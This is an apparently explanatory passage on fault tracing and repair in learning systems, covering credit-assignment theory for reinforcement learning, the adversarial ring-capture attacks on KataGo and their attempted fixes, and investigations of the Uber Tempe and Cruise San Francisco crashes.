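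where the left side is the sum of the separate complexities K(δ_t | **x**, **f**) minus the complexity of all the signals together. Chang and colleagues prove that the functions remain independent of one another after every update if and only if they started out independent and the signals meet this condition. The proof assumes that the update rule changes each function using only that function's own signals.

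No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the paper replaces the condition with a test on a causal graph. An engineer draws each quantity in the training calculation as a point, with arrows to the quantities calculated from it, and marks the points in **x** and **f** as known. If two learning signals both depend on an unmarked quantity, such as an intermediate total, that quantity connects them and the method fails the test.

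Two signals pass if the known points block every path between them, which is formally called d-separation. A path is blocked if it contains a chain (i → m → j) or a fork (i ← m → j) whose middle point m is known, or a collision (i → m ← j) where neither m nor anything calculated from m is known. The engineer can check this from the source code before any training.

### Which methods pass

Policy-gradient methods all fail to correct one decision without affecting others, because the softmax divides every action's score by the same sum. Value methods that look more than one step ahead also fail, because several decisions share a sum of later rewards or estimates. Single-step action-value methods succeed for sequences without cycles. Their only intermediate quantity is the best value at the next state, and each decision has its own unless two decisions in the sequence lead to the same state.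 To keep the decisions fully separate, these methods must also give each action its own weights, as a table of values or a set of separate networks does.

A method can fail the test even if it doesn't spread blame over time. For example, a policy-gradient method that used the single-step error instead of the final result would leave the burrito shop's tortilla and vegetable decisions alone after the first bad review. It would still fail because lowering the score for meat raises the probability of tofu through the softmax, although that side effect is welcome in this case.

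The formal argument also has a gap. The "hidden" sums in the failing methods are simple functions of the record **x**, and the training code is a short fixed program that can calculate every learning signal in any of these methods from **x** and **f**. Read literally, the information condition then holds for policy gradients too. Chang and colleagues rule this out by assuming faithfulness, which means that data are independent only where the graph separates them. But it is well known that faithfulness can fail when known quantities fully determine another. The graph test still picks out a real difference in how the methods calculate their signals, though its link to information theory is weaker than the theorem suggests.

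### The transfer experiments

For a method that passes, the team used the cloned Vickrey society, which Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, designed as a market. Each action belongs to an agent with its own network, and at every state the agents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the reward plus the winning bid at the next state. Its profit is

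U = r + γ max b(s′) − (second-highest bid at s)

where γ discounts later rewards slightly. Every agent has a clone, so in equilibrium the second-highest bid equals the winner's own, and the profit becomes the single-step temporal-difference error. The 2020 paper proves that it is an equilibrium for every agent to bid its true action value.

The 2021 paper's test world was a row of rooms with doors labelled A to F. Each room holds one key, and opening the matching door moves the program forward. Any other choice leaves it where it is, and only the last correct door earns a reward. In one task, the program first learned the sequence A, B, C over ten million training steps. The team then changed the key in the last room, so that the best sequence became A, B, D, and continued training from the same weights. They built nine such changes across three arrangements of decisions, and ran each method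 ten times from different random starting weights.

The experiments compared the market with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method, and with PPOF, a version of PPO that has a separate network for each action. All three needed similar amounts of experience to learn the original tasks, but the market adapted fastest in all nine transfers. In the A, B, C task, its lead was larger when the changed decision came later in the sequence. When only the last decision had to change, PPO needed 13.9 times as much experience as the market, and PPOF needed 6.1 times as much. The record of PPOF's choices shows that it unlearned the correct first two decisions and then relearned them. The market's bids for those decisions also moved, as in the burrito example, but recovered sooner.

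These ratios measure experience, not computing time. Ten million steps took about six hours for the market and three for each of the other two methods, so the market's largest lead is closer to seven to one when measured in hours. The comparison with PPOF suggests that separate networks alone do not explain the lead, but the market also differs from PPOF in choosing by auction and estimating values. The paper doesn't include a cleaner test, which would compare the market with a multi-step version that differs only in its learning signals.

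A further experiment better distinguished the effect of separate weights from that of independent signals. The programs learned the sequence A, C, then learned B, D in a different context, and then returned to the first task. On the return, the market needed less than a tenth of the experience that PPO needed, but PPOF did just as well. Here separate weights seem to have protected the old skill, and independent signals added no visible benefit.

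### When decisions share weights

The theorem excludes most deep networks, because their decisions share weights. Suppose the value of heating is w + h and the value of meat is w + m, where w is a shared weight. With a step size of 0.25, an error of −1 on meat alone lowers w and m by 0.25 each. The value of meat falls by 0.5, and the value of heating falls by 0.25 although its error was zero.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this kind of spillover in DQN, a value-learning program that plays Atari games with one shared network. A single update, using 32 recorded steps of play, changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that such a change would take 1,000 updates. Training on full returns instead of single-step targets made little difference, while replacing deep learning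 with a linear function greatly reduced the changes, which suggests that the network causes them rather than the credit signal. The changes also led the program to try new actions, and removing some of them sometimes reduced its scores, so not all were harmful. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in the values and in the policy reinforce each other.

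Giving each action its own network only partly prevents a correction to one decision from affecting others. In Chang and colleagues' framework, a decision is an action, such as adding meat, and the same network handles that action in every situation. A correction after a bad burrito could therefore lower the value of adding meat to a taco, even if the taco meat comes from another supplier.

### When the sequence has cycles

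If two decisions lead to the same state, both learning signals use the same estimate of its value, so an error in that estimate affects both. Chang and colleagues set cycles aside as special cases, but in their test world any wrong door leaves the program in the same room with the same key, which is a cycle. The best sequences have no cycles, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover attempts in which the program still gets doors wrong, and these matter most during retraining.

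### When the value estimates are wrong

An independent signal can still penalize the wrong decision. Suppose the vegetables were contaminated and the meat was fine. The first bad review gives the same errors as before, 0, 0 and −1, and the program switches to tofu. The tofu burrito also gets a bad review. By then the value of meat has fallen to 0.5 and tofu to 0.3, while the vegetables are still at 0.8. The vegetables' value drops only as the values of the choices after them fall, much as AlphaGo's estimate dropped several moves after its mistake.

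This becomes a serious problem over long sequences. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained value methods on a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 positions. Each position has one correct action out of two, and a wrong one sends the program back to the start. As the lock got longer, the performance of a single-step method fell faster than that of a method using 64-step returns. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the single-step method's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. Multi-step returns also improved results on many of the simulated robot tasks they tried. These returns don't meet Chang and colleagues' criterion, so a designer may have to trade independence for accuracy.

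Value networks for language models have a similar problem. *VinePPO* (2024) compared PPO's value estimates with the average result of 256 fresh completions from each step of a model's reasoning. For most of training, the network ranked possible next steps barely better than chance. *TPPO* (2026) reports that even with further training, such networks don't reliably predict whether a step raised or lowered the chance of success, and getting the sign wrong reverses the relative credit of neighbouring steps. A single-step method would depend even more directly on these differences in value between steps than PPO, which fails the criterion anyway.

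### When more than one decision must change

The experiments assume that all but one of the old decisions remain correct. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced tests that break this assumption by changing the reward in one small area, which alters the best action across the whole environment. If tofu went badly with the usual vegetables, the shop would need to revise both choices. A useful method would then have to update earlier decisions quickly, but single-step learning passes the change back one decision at a time.

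Training for language models mostly assigns credit to a whole attempt rather than to single decisions. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for these models, the common methods GRPO and REINFORCE give every token in an attempt the same credit, which is crude but works for shorter tasks. Credit for individual steps can help, depending on where it comes from. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), adding step-by-step credit from a separate model of good decisions greatly improved a language-model agent trained with GRPO. When a simple rule instead rewarded any action that had an effect, the agent spent more of its steps looking around and checking its inventory, and ended up little better than before training.

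## KataGo's weakness against circular groups and the attempts to repair it

KataGo, the engine that players use to find mistakes in AlphaGo's old games, has a serious fault. David Wu released it in 2019, and its design broadly follows AlphaGo Zero's. With 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

KataGo's networks from every stage of its training are public, so outsiders can test it in ways they never could with AlphaGo. In 2022 a team looked for weaknesses by training other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes two faults that these programs exposed. The programs generally played Go poorly, and a novice on the team beat both of them.

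### A fault that a rule could fix

The first fault involved passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree which remaining stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules in these games score the board as it stands. KataGo without search sometimes passed when its opponent was ahead under those rules, and the opponent then passed too and won. The opponent won 99.9 per cent of its games against this version of KataGo.

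Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory, meaning territory it would keep even if it passed on every later turn. The same opponent then lost all 1,000 games. Against the unpatched version, the patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The rule probably weakened KataGo slightly, since luck alone would usually leave an equal player within about 32 wins of 500, though Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong.

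This is close to a local repair, and it worked without anyone finding the responsible component. Passing is one of 362 possible moves, so a few lines of code between the network and the board can block it without changing any weights. A program can also work out exactly which territory is pass-alive. The network still tends to pass too early, but the rule stops this from affecting the game.

### Large groups that form a ring

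The team then trained a second opponent against the patched KataGo, and this opponent exposed a different fault. In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. An empty point next to a group is called a liberty, and a group with no liberties is captured and removed from the board. KataGo judges the safety of most groups extremely well. But when a large group loops around and connects to itself, KataGo often treats it as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it, and losing that many stones usually loses the game.

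The second opponent won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo without search and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Against members of the public, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The decisive mistake comes before the capture, and a person can find it. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time before move 189. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found such a move. In a sample of games, the last chance to save the group came on average 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used less search, and 8.4 moves before when it used more. KataGo's estimate therefore drops several moves too late, as AlphaGo's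 did in its lost game.

More search helps KataGo but does not remove the weakness. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. The search evaluates positions with the same network, so it may not detect the danger in a line of play until it has followed that line almost to the capture. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it still had a winning move, and it chose a losing move in all five. In five of six other positions, where the capture was only three moves away, 500,000 visits were enough to find a correct move.

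No simple rule could fix this fault, so it had to be repaired through training. A programmer could easily detect a ring, but whether the ring is in danger depends on the fighting around it, which the network is meant to evaluate. A rule that always defended rings would waste moves whenever the rings were safe.

### Training on prepared positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with circular groups. He spent several hours adding examples by hand, including sets in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, so that the network could learn what made a circular group safe. By May 2023, the opponent that had exposed the weakness won none of 400 games against KataGo with search, and about 6 per cent of games when KataGo played without search.

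Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the retrained KataGo. Its win rate against that version rose to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits, and it still won by capturing rings. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent, so the two versions evidently had trouble with somewhat different rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more of this training would work. They first trained a new opponent against KataGo's December 2023 network, and the opponent won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the same opponent won only 3 per cent. The team then trained another opponent against the May 2024 network, which it beat in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, again by capturing rings. Training this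 opponent, including the earlier opponents it was built from, took 9 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

The team also found an unrelated fault in the December 2023 network. KataGo would give away two stones for no benefit and then be unable to recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. An opponent that used this fault won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, which suggests that the training on rings did not cause the fault. After Wu added examples of this fault to the training as well, that opponent won none of 200 games.

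### Nine rounds of iterated training

Prepared positions cover only the kinds of ring that someone has already found. For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new kinds. They trained KataGo against the current opponent until its results stopped improving, then trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the opponent and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

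With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo could usually beat the opponent it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth opponent, trained against the final version, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The team also trained a separate opponent, starting from an early program that did not yet capture rings. It learned to capture them with less than 5 per cent of the computing the repaired KataGo had needed, and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the repair gave some protection when KataGo searched longer.

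The repaired KataGo was also worse at ordinary Go, so the repair was not local. The original version beat it in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted in advance that KataGo might lose some general strength. They had also turned off several of its usual training features to simplify the work, so the games against the ring opponents may not explain the whole loss.

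In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this research, Wu cautioned against reading much into the kind of ring each opponent used. Rings differ in size, in the space inside them and in the stones around them, and these features can combine in a huge number of ways. To a person, the differences between the opponents' rings are subtle and hardly affect how difficult it is to defend. But KataGo's training on one kind of ring carried over poorly to others. Nine rounds can cover only a small fraction of the combinations, and each round required a lot of computing, because training the opponents took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

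### Replacing the convolutional network

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so information about a large group has to pass through many layers. A vision transformer can combine information from distant points in a single layer, which might make it easier to recognise a circular group.

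Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch on games against itself. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring opponent, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. The transformer was not necessarily more resistant, because the same opponent won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two convolutional programs that it had not trained against either. After further training against the transformer, the opponent won 78 per cent of games, even though the transformer used 65,536 visits.

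| Repair | Win rate of an earlier opponent | Win rate of a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Low single digits with enough search | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Testing only against earlier opponents would have made all three repairs look successful. The passing rule is more likely to be permanent, because it applies to every opponent and every position.

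### What happens at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the ring fault inside the network. The 2022 version of KataGo has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each point on the board. The team prepared three pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differed only in the colour or location of one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in only one of them. These differences barely affected the score and did not affect the best move or the safety of any group. An accurate network would therefore evaluate both positions about equally, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

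When the team compared the two positions in each pair, two or three channels at layer 26 differed strongly across the whole board, and the same ones stood out in all three pairs. The difference was weaker in the pair where the ring was safe. In a fourth pair, where the ring was already broken in both positions, these channels showed nothing unusual, which makes it less likely that they simply respond whenever a stone is moved.

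A second comparison used a single position and two versions of KataGo, from before and after its training on rings. The same channels at layer 26 differed again, so the training changed the network most visibly in the same place as completing a ring did.

These results narrow the search, but the error may not begin at layer 26. When the team compared whole layers, the versions trained on rings began to differ clearly from the others at around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem may strongly affect the channels at layer 26 without those channels being its root cause. The technician with the row of eight parts knew what the signal between any two parts should be, but nobody knows what numbers these channels should contain for a ring in danger. A difference between two positions therefore does not show which part made the error.

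The comparisons also do not show that the channels cause KataGo's misjudgement. To test that, the team could have copied the channels' values from a position with a broken ring into the matching position with a complete ring, and checked whether KataGo's evaluation changed. Researchers use interventions like this to locate components in language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the channels might be a good place for targeted repairs, but they do not report trying one. The later training on rings changed weights throughout the network, and KataGo was still vulnerable to new opponents.

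### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 discussion of the weakness, Wu suggested that KataGo had learned a shortcut for counting liberties, in which information passes from one part of a group to the next. The shortcut would work well in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that convolution and a shortage of examples were the main reasons for the fault.

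A simple version of the shortcut shows how it could fail on a ring. Suppose a group has eight stones in a line, each with one liberty of its own. At every step, each stone takes the count it has received from one side, adds its own liberty, and passes the sum to the stone on the other side. It does this in both directions. After seven steps, every stone has the correct total of 8, because the messages stop at the ends of the line. If the stones form a ring instead, there are no ends, and after seven steps each stone has received 7 from the left and 7 from the right. Adding its own liberty gives 15 instead of 8, because the other seven liberties have been counted twice, so the ring looks much safer than it is. This would fit KataGo's overconfidence, although the comparisons at layer 26 don't show whether it uses a shortcut like this.

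The vision transformer is evidence that convolution is not the only cause. It does not need to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, but it still misjudged rings, even on small 11 × 11 boards. Convolution might still make the fault worse. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the ring opponent's success rate from 70.44 per cent. But that test used an existing opponent, and Tseng and colleagues' results show that such a test is a poor guide to how a network will do against a new one. Tseng and colleagues also say that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness.

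Another possible cause is self-play. Rings are rare in normal games, and a program playing itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot. If one side leaves a ring in danger, the other may not notice, so the result of the game doesn't correct the mistake. The effect of the prepared positions supports this explanation. Wu reported that after two months of starting a few tenths of a per cent of games from positions with rings, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving.

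However, a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. The version of KataGo from the nine rounds of training had played many games against opponents that captured rings, and it still failed against new opponents. Amateur players learn to recognise the danger from far fewer examples. This suggests a more general limit on what deep networks learn from examples, at least with current training methods.

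Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is either this style of self-play training or deep learning more generally. Their experiments can't separate the two, because their transformer also learned through self-play. A better test would be to train a program against many different kinds of opponent that don't all share its blind spots, then train a new opponent to look for the ring weakness. If the weakness remained, self-play would be a less likely cause.

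### KataGo in 2026

Wu and other contributors have kept working on the problem. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page says that training to fix blind spots continued through 2025, and that neural networks for Go are still relatively weak at very large groups and races to capture. In May 2026, KataGo's developers added experimental support for training transformers, although the playing engine could not yet run them. By August they had released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the strongest one gives much better analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

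None of these announcements mentions rings, and there appears to be no published test of a new opponent trained against the transformer networks. Their greater strength is weak evidence that they have overcome the fault, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human player when Wang and colleagues found the fault. Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed, which is a reason for doubt, but it was much weaker than KataGo's and had no special training on rings.

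Ordinary games are also a poor test of whether the weakness remains, because large rings rarely appear unless a player deliberately aims for them. Shin Jinseo's handicap win in July 2026, part of a three-game match against KataGo that Shin won two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), is therefore little evidence either way. Finding out would require training a new opponent against the current networks, as Tseng and colleagues did with the earlier ones.

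## The Uber crash in Tempe: tracing a fault through a modular driving system

Tracing the fault inside KataGo stalled at layer 26 because nobody knows what numbers its channels should contain. Many self-driving systems consist of modules that pass one another quantities a person can check, such as a pedestrian's position and speed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car with such a system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, obtained the system's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the logs to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

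### What each stage passes on

A modular driving system runs through the same stages many times a second:

- Sensing collects camera images, radar echoes and lidar measurements. Lidar finds the distance to an object by timing reflected laser light.
- Perception turns these measurements into a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian".
- Tracking matches each object to the same object in earlier lists, which gives it a speed and a direction.
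- Prediction takes the tracked objects and produces likely paths for each of them.
- Planning chooses a path and speed for the car that keep it clear of the predicted paths.
- Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers divide driving systems into modules in different ways. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, list four modules: perception, localisation (finding the car's own position), planning and control. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe modular design as the state of the art. They say its fixed interfaces let engineers check and update one part without revalidating the whole system.

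Tracking matters because a single observation gives an object's position but not its velocity. Suppose a person is 2 metres from the kerb and, one second later, 3.5 metres. She is walking at 1.5 metres per second, and at that speed she will be 8 metres from the kerb in another three seconds. Without the first observation, the system could not tell whether she was walking or standing still.

### From detection to impact

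Uber's system sorted objects into vehicles, bicyclists, pedestrians and "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's tracking history with a typical goal for its class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as static. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the system could predict their path from their speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system restarted its prediction without the object's history.

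The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph, and Herzberg was crossing from the left. The log records these outputs:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
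| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected Herzberg early and kept detecting her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system took her for a static object, so the planner planned to steer to her right, the direction she was walking in. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the system recognised an emergency.

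By the time the system registered a problem, it was too late to stop within its own limits. It could brake at up to 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, and its braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the logged speeds shows that it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. At that moment it predicted that a bicycle was riding along the next lane. In the terms used for AlphaGo's lost game, the decisive mistakes were the predictions up to that point, a second before the system registered a problem.

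### The emergency rules and the missing backups

Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system held back its braking for up to one second when avoiding a collision required braking beyond its limits. The NTSB calls this action suppression. During that time, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. If the danger remained after one second, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

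In Tempe, action suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and then the alert sounded. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each might have misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems.

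The remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while competitors such as Cruise used two.

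The system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its classifications were wrong, but the rules that discarded the object's history, delayed the braking and switched off Volvo's system all worked as Uber had designed them. Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because its operators regularly encountered them and were trained for it. The failure came largely from how these conditions combined. Delaying the braking for a second so that the operator can act is much safer when the operator is watching, and discarding an object's history does little harm if its class rarely changes.

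### What Uber changed

Because the log contained the output of each stage, NTSB and Uber could connect the crash to specific rules. NTSB's more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes Uber had made by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. The right-hand column below estimates what each change would have done in Tempe on its own.

| Change | Likely effect of this change alone |
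|---|---|
| Pedestrians can have the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | None, because the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian |
| Objects keep their tracking history when their class changes | Might have prevented the crash |
| No action suppression | Alert and gradual slowdown one second earlier |
| Hard braking even when a collision is unavoidable | Impact speed less than 1 mph lower |
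| Braking can build up four times as fast | None |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on | Would probably have prevented the crash |

To leave Volvo's system on, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system had priority when both tried to brake. Uber also put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sets off a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

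Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its software of September 2018. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid her. The new software included all of Uber's changes to its own system, along with others, so the simulation doesn't show which changes allowed the car to avoid her. None of the rule changes in the table explains why the new version classified her correctly.

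The evidence that the repairs were local is limited. Uber had feared that removing action suppression would increase false alarms, but it reported no increase afterward. However, it was now testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. False alarms are also less dangerous at the lower speed.

The investigation traced errors to the classifier but did not determine what caused them. The NTSB at one point attributes the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk, yet it also describes how the system handled pedestrians it had identified away from crosswalks. The published log doesn't show why the class kept changing, or whether the bicycle at Herzberg's side contributed to the errors. An engineer could make the later stages less sensitive to such errors, as Uber did, without knowing why they happened.

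### Which single change would have prevented the crash

Each of the three changes to emergency braking would have achieved little on its own. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from 43 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres even if the brakes reach that deceleration at once, so the rule against hard braking in unavoidable collisions applied. Removing only action suppression would have made this rule take effect a second earlier, while removing only the rule would have left the car just 0.2 seconds to brake.

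If Uber had removed both but kept the old limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have fallen from 39 mph to about 35. If it had also adopted the new limit, the speed would have fallen to about 23 mph. These estimates assume that Herzberg was standing at the point of impact and that maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s². An engineer who tested one rule at a time would have found that none made much difference.

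The effect of keeping the tracking history is harder to judge. Herzberg crossed the 13.6-foot-wide left lane in about 2.4 seconds. A straight-line prediction at that speed, made as she entered the lane, would have put her in front of the car in time for it to brake. But at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had a very short history for her and still predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal for vehicles and bicycles. Whether a longer history would have outweighed the goal depends on how the predictor combined the two. Stable classification as a pedestrian would probably have been enough even under the old rules, since the system could then have used her speed.

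The evidence for Volvo's braking is stronger. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. With its braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, and the stated upper limit for pedestrian detection was 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when the braking would have started. In a test on a closed course, Thatcham Research drove the same model at the correct speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

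At least three things could each have prevented the crash: a correct and stable classification, Volvo's braking, and an attentive operator. A common test for a cause is whether the accident would have happened without it. By this test, the absence of each was a cause. Action suppression was clearly part of the problem, but it fails the test because another rule would have held back the braking anyway. The test identifies single changes that would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't rank them, and it misses a fault when another fault would have had the same effect.

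The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Someone deciding what to repair would instead compare how many other accidents each change would prevent. Keeping the tracking history helps with any object that the system keeps reclassifying, whereas dismissing one operator leaves the next one with the same dull task.

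### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator.

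The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and came to a stop 1.78 seconds later. Its next response depended on where the collision had occurred. A frontal collision called for an emergency stop, and a side collision for pulling over to the outermost lane. The collision detector located the impact from the tracked positions of nearby objects. But the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar detected only her raised leg, and the track placed her at the side. The car therefore began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

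The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the wrong label for that lane's edge, so the planner did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car kept moving until its wheel sensors registered a mismatch between the wheels, which triggered a stop for a different reason.

Exponent calls the wrong collision type the root cause of this second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Yet the two errors look equally necessary, since correcting either one would apparently have kept the car still. The system's classification of the woman had also become intermittent before the impact, but Exponent could rule this out as a cause of the decision to pull over, because the collision response treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

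As in Tempe, the investigators found no hardware failures or software faults. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that developers need to look for defects and also for "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but its design is inadequate. The car had tracked the woman until after the other vehicle struck her. Koopman thinks the car should therefore at least have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again, and that a system has to cope with map errors because they are inevitable.

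### How engineers debug these systems

Shaw and colleagues searched for research published from 2015 to early 2025 on locating, explaining and repairing faults in modular driving systems, as distinct from testing them for failures. The search returned 6,641 results, and they kept 15 studies after screening the 2,000 most relevant. They did not focus on systems that drive with a single network because most debugging methods need access to separate modules.

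One standard way to find faults in ordinary software is to compare the parts that run in failed tests with those that run in successful ones. Engineers first check functions that run only in failed tests. This works poorly for driving because perception, prediction and planning all run on every trip, often hundreds or thousands of times, whether or not the trip ends in a crash. An engineer would have to mark individual outputs as right or wrong, and even that is difficult because a prediction that a bicycle will follow its lane is usually correct.

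Another method, delta debugging, removes parts of a failing test to find the smallest version that still fails. In a simulated version of the Tempe crash, an engineer could remove the bicycle or vary Herzberg's walking speed and see whether the system still kept changing its classification of her. Several of the 15 studies adapt similar ideas. One simplifies test scenarios, and a tool called ROCAS searches for root causes by changing both the physical scene and the software. About half the studies tested their methods only in simulation or the laboratory.

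Driving also runs in a closed loop, in which each output changes what the sensors measure next. If perception misses a pedestrian, the car keeps its speed, and the next images show her closer and from a different angle. A late error may therefore be a consequence of an early one. The loop also limits what engineers can learn by replaying a log, because the recorded sensor data match the situation only until the new software does something different. Uber's finding that the new software classified Herzberg at 88 metres relied only on data from before that point. The simulation of what happened after the car braked relied on the assumption that she would have kept walking as she did. The conclusion that the car would have avoided her is still fairly safe, because it would have had more than four seconds of extra braking. A conclusion based on a smaller change would depend much more on such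 assumptions.

Automatic repair has a related problem. A program can search for a code change that makes a failed scenario succeed, but Shaw and colleagues warn that the change may fit the test scenarios too closely and cause new faults elsewhere. A repair therefore needs testing in many situations besides the one that exposed the fault.

Modules are also becoming more dependent on one another. Traditionally, prediction came first and planning used its results. Newer designs let the two influence each other, because what other drivers will do depends partly on what the car does. Ullrich and colleagues expect this to improve driving but weaken the case for checking modules separately, since feedback between modules can lead to bad behaviour even when every value passed between them is within its permitted range.

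## Driving with one network: what can be traced and what can be repaired

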